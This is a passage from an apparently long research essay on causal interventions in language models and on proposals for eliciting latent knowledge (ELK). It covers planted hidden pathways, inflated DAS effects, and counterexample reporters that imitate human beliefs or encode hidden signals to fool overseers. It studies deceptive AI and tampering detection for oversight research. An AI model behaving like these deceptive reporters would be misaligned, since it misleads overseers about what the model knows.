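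In the vault, a search trained on the scale could combine a disconnected record of the vault state with a dormant direction that leads to "0 g", which would produce a false "physical only" verdict. A search trained on the report could produce a false "report only" verdict in the same way, and the two results would form a double dissociation between variables the network doesn't use. If the dormant direction affected both answers, the verdict would be a false "both".

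Exchanging the whole state at that location would reveal the fault, because a dormant direction hardly changes when it takes its natural values. We should also remove the part of the subspace that doesn't affect later layers and repeat the exchange. Asking about the light beam would also help, because a direction that only leads to "0 g" shouldn't affect that answer.

### Departures from natural states

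After the false exchange, the second neuron held −1, a value that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, showed that exchanges often create states outside the natural range, even when every number in them comes from a real input. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the center. They also proved that some exchanges of single coordinates must leave the natural region unless it is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

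They also measured the effect in language models. Under three common methods, including Boundless DAS, the altered states differed from natural ones more than two samples of natural states differed from each other. That alone doesn't make a result wrong. A change is harmless if it doesn't affect any later computation, as with the first neuron in the small network. It is *pernicious* if it switches on a hidden pathway, a computation that stays inactive on natural inputs. The pathway may produce the answer the researcher expects, or change behavior the researcher isn't measuring.

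Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from a hidden pathway depends on the claim. The pathway may not matter if we claim only that a subspace can control the answer, but it does if we claim that the network uses the subspace to predict the answer.

Across the vault's four inputs, the guard sometimes believes the diamond is there when it is gone, but he never believes it is gone when it is there. Exchanging *B* in a scene with a diamond creates the combination that never occurs naturally, so the answer "200 g, missing" could come from a hidden pathway.

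We can fill the gap with scenes in which a colleague phones the guard and wrongly says that the diamond has been stolen. If the network handles these scenes correctly, we can compare its altered state after the exchange with a natural state that has the same meaning. We could also train the subspace to keep altered states close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues did this in a 7-billion-parameter model by adding a loss term, without reducing accuracy, but the term reduces both harmless and harmful departures from natural states.

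### Planted pathways

To test a detector, we need interventions that we know worked in the wrong way. Liu and Chen (2026) created them in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a separate study from the one on moving objects, by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B, and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The keys near the cabinet", and to choose a pronoun, such as "he" after "The king from Paris said that".

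Each pathway unit computes

*a* = max(0, *u* · *x* − *b*),

where *x* is the input to a later layer and *u* is a fixed direction. They set the threshold *b* slightly above the highest value of *u* · *x* on any of the task's prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model answers exactly as before. An exchange that pushes *x* past the threshold switches the unit on, and the unit then pushes the answer one way or the other.

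After every exchange, they ran the model again with the pathways switched off. They counted an exchange as a *wrong-mechanism success* if it produced the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off. The study covers 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions.

In three versions, the pathway pushes some neurons outside their natural range. In the fourth, called *in-range*, it acts through 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so only the combination of their activations is unnatural.

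A natural way to look for wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the altered state lies from natural states at the place of the exchange. Liu and Chen also devised a *clamping test*, which looks at what happens afterward:

1. Record the range of every later neuron on natural inputs that lead to the same answer.
2. Repeat the exchange while holding each neuron within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

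A stricter version first moves each layer's activity toward similar natural activity, so it can also detect unusual combinations. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen success produced by the wrong mechanism above a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

| Method | Pathways outside the natural range | In-range pathways |
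|---|---|---|
| distance to natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| moving toward natural activity, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distances in the first row are measured to the nearest natural state and to a flat approximation of the natural states around it. On the pronoun task, both distances scored below 0.5 in every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger change. A researcher who accepted only exchanges that stayed close to natural states could therefore favor those that succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

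The high clamping scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look because, for one kind of planted unit, clamping does almost the same thing as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. The in-range pathways are the real test, and results on them are uneven. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, no method was reliably better than guessing.

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with out-of-range pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task got most of their effect from those pathways. On verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% to 7% in GPT-2 Small and from 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen ran these searches in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues advise, so that advice doesn't protect against hidden pathways in later layers.

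A penalty for unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2 Small, the only model they tried it on. In a matched comparison on the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on out-of-range pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help when they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

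Liu and Chen made the planted pathways strong enough to be worth exploiting, so those tests can't show how often such pathways occur naturally. To find out, they also applied the clamping test to unmodified models. With ordinary exchanges, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. They also made DAS avoid its usual direction and the single direction along which the states varied most. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, but none of the 2,232 successes depended heavily on such neurons. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the directions they excluded.

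Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of its 71 on pronouns failed the clamping test. All of these failures came from exchanges at the last word of the prompt. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows which mechanism is genuine in an unmodified model, and clamping may itself cause later layers to compensate.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against out-of-range pathways. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of the successes that used out-of-range pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones, so in-range pathways could be common in ordinary models without this check detecting them.

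In the vault experiment, a hidden pathway that leads to "0 g" would give a false "physical only" result, one that leads to "missing" would give a false "report only", and one that leads to both would give a false "both". The clamping test would need some changes before we could use it. It covers neurons only at the last position, but an exchange in the story reaches the question through attention, so we would also have to clamp the positions in between. The test also needs natural inputs with the same pair of answers. Looped scenes with an empty vault provide "0 g, present", and the false alarms provide "200 g, missing".

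Two simpler checks don't require clamping. The first is the removal test described earlier, which should leave the answer unchanged if only a hidden pathway uses the subspace. The second uses the lists of objects and weights in the proposed experiment. These would expose a pathway that always pushes toward the same answer, because the right weight after the exchange depends on the base text.

### Parts that exceed the whole

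In GPT-2 Small, the learned direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the model's lead, while the whole state at the same position removed 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied why part of a state so often seems to have a larger effect than the whole state. On one benchmark, DAS scored a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Researchers usually take a larger effect as better evidence that they have isolated the variable.

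Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to first order, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. "To first order" means that the log-odds of an answer change in proportion to the state, as they roughly do for small changes. If *w* is the change in log-odds per unit of each number in the state, and Δ is the difference between the source state and the base state, then

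*w* · Δ = *w* · *P*Δ + *w* · (Δ − *P*Δ).

The left side is the effect of copying the whole state, and the right side contains the effects of exchanging the subspace and of exchanging everything else. The subspace's effect can exceed the whole state's only if exchanging everything else moves the answer in the opposite direction. The first two neurons of Makelov and colleagues' network are an extreme case. Exchanging one direction changed the output from 1 to −1. Exchanging the direction at right angles to it would have had an equal and opposite effect, and exchanging both did nothing.

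For a case with two readouts, suppose the state has two numbers, *p* and *q*. The log-odds of "200 g" are 3*p* − *q*, and the log-odds of "present" are *p* − *q* + 1. Both feeds are looped. The base vault holds the diamond and has the state (1, 1), while the source vault is empty and has the state (−1, −1).

| What we exchange | Log-odds of "200 g" | Log-odds of "present" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | +2, 200 g | +1, present |
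| *p* | −4, 0 g | −1, missing |
| *q* | +4, 200 g | +3, present |
| both | −2, 0 g | +1, present |

Copying the whole state, both *p* and *q*, lowers the log-odds of "200 g" by 4. Exchanging *p* alone lowers them by 6, and exchanging *q* alone raises them by 2. For the guard's report, the effects are −2 for *p* and +2 for *q*, so copying both leaves the report unchanged. This is the correct result, because the guard is watching a loop. But exchanging *p* alone makes him report the diamond missing, which gives a false "both".

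DAS is drawn to such parts because its usual loss keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more likely. If we train on the scale alone in this example, the search settles on the direction (0.97, 0.23), which lowers the log-odds of "200 g" by 6.5 and again makes the guard say "missing". For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect that one direction can have, as a multiple of the whole state's effect, is

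½ (1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between *w* and Δ. At 45 degrees the ratio is 1.2, which explains why the mixture in the earlier two-number example had a lower loss on the scale than the direction of *S*. At about 78 degrees it is 3.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured ratios of this size at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. With the usual loss, a DAS direction for movie-review sentiment had 3.0 times the effect of the whole state in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. They then replaced only the loss with the squared difference between the direction's effect and the whole state's. Across fourteen models, this reduced the direction's effect from far above the whole state's to close to it.

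Inside the network, DAS also had a larger effect than whole-state patching at most of the places tested, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Changing the loss removed most of that difference too. The difference therefore comes largely from how the search is trained and isn't a sign that the subspace isolates the variable more cleanly.

Aiming for the right size doesn't guarantee the right direction. In the example with *p* and *q*, moving along either of two directions lowers the log-odds of "200 g" by exactly 4. Moving along (0.71, 0.71) leaves the guard's report unchanged, but moving along (0.95, −0.32) also lowers the log-odds of "present" to −0.6, which makes him say "missing". We can tell the two directions apart only by measuring the report.

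Inflation can also produce a false "physical only" by lowering the cross-transfer score. Suppose copying the whole state flips 65% of the answers about the scale and 65% of the answers about the guard's report, and random subspaces flip 35% of each. A subspace trained on the scale flips 95% of the scale answers and 65% of the report answers. Its cross-transfer is (0.65 − 0.35)/(0.95 − 0.35) = 0.50, which suggests only partial control of the report, even though the subspace flips as many report answers as the whole state does. The score is low only because the effect on the scale is inflated. A search trained on the report could produce a false "report only" in the same way.

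Tanyel and Ayvaz turned the comparison into a three-step reporting check and wrote a library, OwnEffect, that computes the values. For the vault, we would report the effect of whole-state patching next to every learned effect, measured at the same place and on the same pairs, with separate values for the scale and the report. Log-odds are better for this than flipped answers, because once whole-state patching is enough to flip the answer, counting flips can't show any excess effect.

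The comparison can go wrong because copying the state at one word may have little effect when the model also reads other words. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, the two reviews differed in an adjective and a verb, and copying the state at either word moved the answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer. We should therefore also copy the states at several words together before concluding that the network doesn't use a place.

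Exchanging the true world variable can also change the report more than copying the whole state does. For example, the base might have a live camera and a diamond, while the source has a looped camera and an empty vault. The guard says "present" in both, so copying the whole state leaves his report unchanged. Under H1, exchanging *S* alone makes him say "missing", because the base's camera still works. Measured against the whole state, this correct result would look entirely like excess. The whole state is a fair reference only when the algorithm predicts the source's own answer, which is another reason to choose pairs that differ only in the variable we exchange.

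## Arguments by counterexample: interventions as a way to elicit latent knowledge

Researchers have also proposed using interventions to train the reporter, the extra output in the ELK problem that should tell people whether the diamond is really in the vault. The evidence about these proposals is mostly thought experiments. Someone suggests a rule for training or selecting reporters, and a critic looks for a reporter that satisfies the rule at least as well as the direct translator does but still answers with what a person would believe.

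### What a counterexample can show

A rule that rewards reporters whose answers respond to changes in the predictor's state favors the direct translator over the human simulator, because only the direct translator's answer changes if the diamond disappears behind a looped feed. But the Alignment Research Center describes a third reporter that also earns this reward. It works out what a person would conclude from the footage, then uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. If the footage would leave a person 90% sure that the diamond is there, this reporter answers "missing" for an arbitrary tenth of the states. Its answers respond to the state but contain no more information about the diamond than the footage does.

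An interchange intervention would expose this reporter, because its answer after an exchange would match the high-level causal model's prediction only by chance.

The counterexample proves that the rule can't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that training would produce the dishonest one. Most of the Center's counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, so a rule that fails in a counterexample might still work on a network where translation is easy. A counterexample is also weaker than a theorem like the one by Friedl and colleagues, which covers every system that meets its assumptions.

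In early 2022, the Center held a contest for proposals and received 197. It awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The judges gave prizes to proposals that they thought survived all the counterexamples listed so far. The results included a further counterexample for each family of winning proposals, though some of these relied on more pessimistic assumptions than the earlier ones.

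### The smallest change that alters an answer

Abram Demski won a prize for the proposal closest to the causal test. It has four steps:

1. A person questions the reporter about a scene and chooses an answer to change, such as "Yes, the diamond is on the pedestal."
2. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the other answer.
3. The predictor recomputes everything downstream of the change.
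4. The reporter answers other questions about the new state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

This approach is appealing because the person knows what has changed, however complicated the scene is. Suppose they ask for a state in which the diamond is gone but the footage is the same. With the direct translator, the search can change the predictor's estimate of what is on the pedestal, and the answers about the scale and the light beam should then change too. The human simulator bases its answers on the footage, so the search either fails or changes the footage, and either result shows that the answers come from the simulator.

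The Center raised two objections. The first is that there may be no small, fixed set of variables to change. A predictor might store a list of claims in some internal language, and the location of each claim might depend on which others it recorded first. Changing one answer could then require changing many parts of the state, with no clear way to separate changes to the fact from side effects.

In the second objection, the reporter checks one fixed part of the state, called the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the footage. If something has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as code for an assumption, such as "the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who reasons from it. Altering the signal takes a smaller change than altering the predictor's estimate of the diamond, so the search selects it. The later answers are then consistent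 with each other, and the person sees nothing wrong.

Adding random noise to the state might erase the message. But the message could survive if the reporter repeats it in many places, and the noise could also disturb the direct translator.

A physical readout is a better defense if it comes from the predictor rather than the reporter. Only the reporter uses the signal, so altering it leaves the predicted reading of the sealed scale at 200 g. The reporter then outputs that the diamond is gone, which conflicts with the predicted weight. This check is less independent in a language model, where the same network produces both answers. It would also miss a change that affects the scale's answer too, pushing it toward "0 g" by another route, as the pathways that Liu and Chen planted do.

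Interchange interventions avoid part of the problem because they take the new values from a real source input, so a message can't be encoded in them. However, distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for the direction to intervene on, and Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can find one that works through a dormant part of the network. A message encoded in the new values is an extreme version of the same fault.

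### Restricting what the reporter reads

A second family of proposals limits the reporter's access to the predictor, because the human simulator reads the predicted footage while the direct translator reads earlier results. Christiano and colleagues had considered penalizing a reporter for depending on variables downstream of what really happens. The contest results credit six people, including Jacob Hilton and Holden Karnofsky, with related ideas. One idea penalizes the reporter for reading more variables. Another trains a second network to reconstruct the footage from those variables and penalizes the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds.

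The predictor can sometimes compute that a deception will succeed before it computes what the deception hides. Suppose a plan begins by putting a photograph in front of the camera. One early variable is then enough to predict that a person will see a diamond, but predicting what happens to the real diamond requires following the rest of the plan. A reporter that chooses its variables separately for each scene will therefore receive a lower penalty here if it reports what the person believes.

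Forcing the reporter to read the same few variables every time prevents this, but it fails if the predictor doesn't store each fact in a fixed place. Another option is to show each of many reporters a random part of the state, in the hope that some parts are enough for translation but not for simulation. However, if simulation needs far fewer variables than translation, almost every part that allows translation will also allow simulation.

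H3 infers the state of the vault from the guard's belief, so its world variable is downstream of its belief variable. A penalty on downstream variables would therefore wrongly favor the belief variable, whereas the causal test doesn't assume an order between the two.

### A reporter that can't model a mind

If the reporter has no model of human thinking, it can't predict what a person will believe. Several entrants therefore suggested penalizing reporters that are useful for predicting people. For example, a second network could read the reporter's activations and try to predict how sure a person will be of their answer. If it succeeds, the reporter probably contains a model of the person.

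The Center's counterexample is a human simulator whose workings are scrambled so that no other network can use them. Many cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Simpler scrambling would defeat the contest proposals. It is far from obvious that training would produce a scrambled simulator by accident, but a penalty on recognizable models of people would push training toward one.

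Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant known as "P", won prizes for proposals to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state should still be enough to answer many questions, but not to predict in detail what a person will believe. The counterexample is a compressor that first works out what a person would believe about those questions, then encodes only those beliefs. Its code can be shorter than an honest one because it leaves out everything about the predictor's state that means nothing to a person.

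The Center was unsure whether this is computationally feasible, because the most obvious version has to go through every possible world. The Center expected the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. A variable like that could pass the causal test in one kind of scene and fail in another.

None of this can remove the predictor's model of the guard, because the predictor needs that model to forecast what he will do. The report readout relies on the same model.

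### Actions that nobody took

Trainers can also ask the reporter about a plan that wasn't carried out. The reporter receives the footage from before and after the vault's machinery acted, then must predict whether the diamond would still be there if the machinery had done something else. There is no footage of the alternative, so the reporter can't get the answer from the recording. If it relies heavily on the footage that followed the actual plan, the trainers have a reason to penalize it.

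A human simulator can get around this by predicting the footage that the alternative plan would have produced and then judging it as a person would. If that plan includes the photograph, the simulator still answers that the diamond is there. The remaining hope is that the direct translator is smaller. Both need a copy of the predictor, perhaps a compressed one, but the simulator also needs a model of a person, while the translator needs a translation. Which is smaller depends on the network. Somebody also has to supply correct answers about events that never took place.

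Changing an action is an intervention on the input, so the predictor recomputes everything that follows from the action, including the footage. Swapping values inside the network can also create combinations that no plan would produce, such as an empty vault and a guard who has a clear view but believes the diamond is there. Swapping is therefore better for separating *S* from *B*, but it risks activating hidden pathways.

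### Whether the diamond appears for the usual reason

Christiano later reframed the problem in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) so that it no longer needs a reporter. He starts with scenes in which nobody has tampered with anything and the diamond usually appears on camera. The task is to explain, from the predictor's weights, why it predicts that the diamond will appear. We then check whether the same explanation applies to a new scene that also shows a diamond. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake between two frames, the original explanation no longer applies, even though the picture looks the same.

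Real networks may have many reasons for one prediction, and nobody knows in advance which are bad. Christiano suggests a cautious rule that starts with a number ε larger than the share of training scenes that involve tampering. A set of reasons counts as plausibly good if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases, and a new scene is accepted only if every plausibly good set explains it.

Suppose ε is 0.2%. In the training scenes, the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it (90%), because a lock stopped a thief (9.9%), or because of tampering that the trainers missed (0.1%). The first two reasons account for 99.9% of the scenes, so they form a plausibly good set. No set that omits either of them reaches 99.8%. The rule therefore rejects tampering and accepts the lock.

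Suppose that thefts are rarer and the shares are 99.75%, 0.15% and 0.1%. "Nobody tried" and "tampering" now add up to 99.85%, which makes them a plausibly good set too. That set doesn't explain a diamond saved by the lock, so the rule raises a false alarm.

A novel defense would cause the same trouble, since it is also an unusual reason for the diamond to be safe. Christiano's answer is to use two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. With one sensor, no point on the causal path to its reading stands out, but with two we can look for the point where their causal histories meet. A clever lock and an ordinary quiet night both affect the sensors through that point, by keeping the diamond in place, while a thief who fakes both readings bypasses it.

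This is close to the reasoning behind the physical and report readouts. In live scenes, the scale and the guard's answer have a common ancestor, which under H1 is *S*. But Christiano's method is meant to recognize a familiar causal path without naming the variables on it, while the causal test is meant to establish what one variable represents.

Counterexamples and interventions could be useful together. In one of Christiano's test cases, a character in a story gets a factual question wrong, either because the language model lacks the answer or because it represents the character as not knowing it. Replacing the world variable with one that carries the right answer should correct the character in the first case and change nothing in the second.

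### What became of the reframing

The method depends on having scenes that are known to be free of tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives a reason to expect them: an AI might first learn from human demonstrations, which people understand well enough to rule out tampering, and only later learn to pursue reward in ways that are harder to follow. One of its datasets consists of short Python programs that may remove an object called "Diamond" from a vault. A model predicts the output of several checks on whether the object is still there, and some programs interfere with the checks. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data rather than training an AI to tamper, so the benchmark tests detection but not how an AI would try to avoid it.

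*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested detectors that use a model's internal features to flag inputs unlike those in its training environment. The detectors worked well on only some tasks. They may also flag inputs that differ from the training inputs even when the same mechanism produces the model's output.

The theory has made less progress. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three parts: defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations, and checking whether an explanation covers a particular case. It names finding explanations as the main technical risk. In 2026, a researcher at the Center wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Many colleagues remained optimistic, but the work was "mostly on the back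 burner" while they studied why models perform well.

It also may not always be possible to tell two mechanisms apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *aⁿ* leaves remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes for every *a*, but so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each factor minus one) all divide 560.

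A network that had learned only this test would classify 561 as prime and have no internal variable that distinguishes it from a prime. Similarly, a predictor might forecast reassuring footage without representing whether the diamond is safe or the footage is false. A reporter could not then learn to tell the truth, and an exchange could not find the variable because it would not exist. The Center's post gives about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

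There is a better test for primes. If *n* is prime, a number's square leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n* only if the number itself leaves remainder 1 or *n* − 1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1, so 561 can't be prime. A weight reading can provide a similar test in the vault. If the predictor correctly gives 200 g when the diamond is safe and 0 g when a looped feed hides its theft, it must already distinguish the two cases. The worry remains for deceptions that would look the same to every sensor the predictor has learned to forecast.

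### An observer with a better view

The hardest objection to the causal test is that a subspace may pass it without being a world variable. Suppose a subspace controls the model's predictions about the scale and the light beam, but doesn't affect its prediction of the guard's report in looped scenes. The subspace might still represent what an instrument shows, what the story's narrator asserts, or what someone better placed than the guard would say, such as an inspector who walks into the vault.

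The Center found the same problem in proposals to train the reporter on increasingly careful judges, *H*(1), *H*(2), …, in the hope that it would learn the truth they converge toward. The reporter might instead learn to imitate a later judge, *H*(*M*), who is more careful than any in the training data but can still miss some kinds of tampering.

We can separate the facts from any rival by choosing a base and a source in which the facts differ but the rival's version is the same. If the subspace carried only the rival's version, exchanging it would change nothing. Every text in the table describes a looped feed and says that the diamond weighs 200 g and a glass copy 150 g.

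| Rival | Base | Source | If it carries the facts | If it carries the rival's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an inspector who looks but doesn't weigh | diamond | glass copy that fools him | scale shows 150 g | scale shows 200 g |
| the scale's display | diamond, scale working | empty, display stuck at 200 g | light beam reaches the wall | light beam stays blocked |
| the narrator | diamond, as he says | empty, though he insists otherwise | scale shows 0 g | scale shows 200 g |

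An exchange can also change nothing because it failed, so we need the opposite pairs too. In these, the facts stay the same and the rival's version differs, for instance because someone has wrongly told the inspector about a theft. Exchanging a variable that represents his belief should then change his report. The narrator is the most difficult case, because the text can show that his account is false only through details such as a beam of light on the far wall, and a small model may treat it as true. This case still matters because a model could answer the reality questions in Steele and colleagues' experiments by repeating what the narrator said.

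These tests rule out rival interpretations of the variable one at a time. They can't rule out that it tracks the beliefs of an imaginary observer who happens to be right in every scene we use. We could also ask what an extra sensor would have shown, even if nobody installed one, but the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains why this can fail. Given strong evidence that the sensor doesn't exist, the predictor has to model an impossible situation, and its predictions may be very strange. For some kinds of tampering, no possible sensor would reveal what had happened.

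A perfect replacement is one such case. If a thief swaps the diamond for an atom-for-atom copy, every present measurement comes out the same. Only questions about earlier events, such as the scale's reading during the swap, could distinguish the copy from the original. So even if tests have ruled out that a variable tracks what the guard, the inspector or the narrator would report, it could still track the report of a judge who misses something else.

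### Labels that some interpretation makes true

Another objection comes from model theory, the branch of logic that studies how the truth of sentences depends on which objects their words refer to. Any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some assignment of words to objects. A teacher's answers about the vault are such a set, and a trained reporter can treat the predictor's internal states as the objects the words refer to.

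Suppose every scene produces a different state in the predictor. The reporter can then use "the diamond is on the pedestal" to mean "the state is one of those for which the teacher says yes". Under that definition, all the teacher's answers are true, including those in which a photograph fooled the teacher. The reporter's translation is accurate under this definition, but it gives the same answers as a human simulator, so requiring an accurate translation isn't enough. The translation must also fit how the predictor uses its states.

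Causal tests can provide this only if something limits the map. They seem sufficient because the predictor's later computation also uses those states, but Sutter and colleagues show that an unrestricted map can fit an algorithm under every exchange as well. Without a limit on the map, the objection therefore applies to interventions too.

The proposed vault experiment has two such limits, a linear map and training on the scale alone. The teacher's mistakes don't affect the experiment either, because the targets can be the network's own predictions rather than a teacher's judgments of which answer is right.

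More than one name can still fit the same value. If everything in the texts that weighs 200 g and blocks the beam is a diamond, "diamond" and "opaque object weighing 200 g" fit equally well. More readouts and more varied objects reduce the number of names that fit. Even when the world variable is named as intended, it holds only the network's estimate, so it will be wrong if the network incorrectly estimates that the lock held.

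### The causal check in MechELK

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, add an intervention to a method for eliciting what language models know but don't say. It has three stages:

1. **Locate.** They attach each possible answer to a question and compare the features that a sparse autoencoder finds for the right answer with those for the wrong ones. They keep the 20 features that differ most, at the layer where copying in the state from the text with the right answer does most to make the model give that answer.
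2. **Verify.** They add a small multiple of each feature's direction **v** to the state at the last position, then subtract the same amount instead, and compare the probabilities of the right answer.
3. **Elicit.** They add a weighted sum of the directions that passed and let the model answer.

The score in the second stage is

[*P*(right answer, after adding ε**v**) − *P*(right answer, after subtracting ε**v**)] / 2ε,

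and a direction passes if it scores above 0.15. This is a causal check, since it changes the network and measures the effect. But the effect is always on the answer to the question being asked. There is no report readout and no separate question about a consequence. A direction can pass because it carries the fact, because it carries what someone would say about the fact, or because it makes one answer word more likely. The first stage even favors answer words, because it copies the last state of a text that ends with the answer.

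The method as described also needs the right answer to score each question, and in the vault nobody has it. The same scores set the direction used in the third stage, so the method pushes the model toward an answer the researchers already have, then counts how often the model gives it. A high success rate shows that the push works, but not that the model knew the answer. A simple control is to mark a wrong answer as right and repeat the procedure. If the model then gives the wrong answer about as often, the method hasn't measured knowledge.

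We should also be somewhat cautious about the reported figures. Park and colleagues give an average accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 78.5% for contrast-consistent search and 75.6% for a linear probe, but the six results they list for each method average 83.4%, 74.0% and 68.4%, respectively. On one dataset, leaving out the second stage lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 76.1% and raised the false positive rate from 12.7% to 24.3%. We would expect keeping only directions that favor the right answer to improve accuracy somewhat, whatever those directions represent.

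The missing readouts would be easy to add. That dataset, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people often get wrong, so there is usually a mistaken belief to ask about. One question, for example, is whether swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. For each direction that passes, we could also ask the model what a medical scan will show a month later, and what a child who believes the seeds grow will tell her brother. A direction for the fact should change the prediction about the scan but not the one about what the child says, and a direction for the child's belief should do the reverse.
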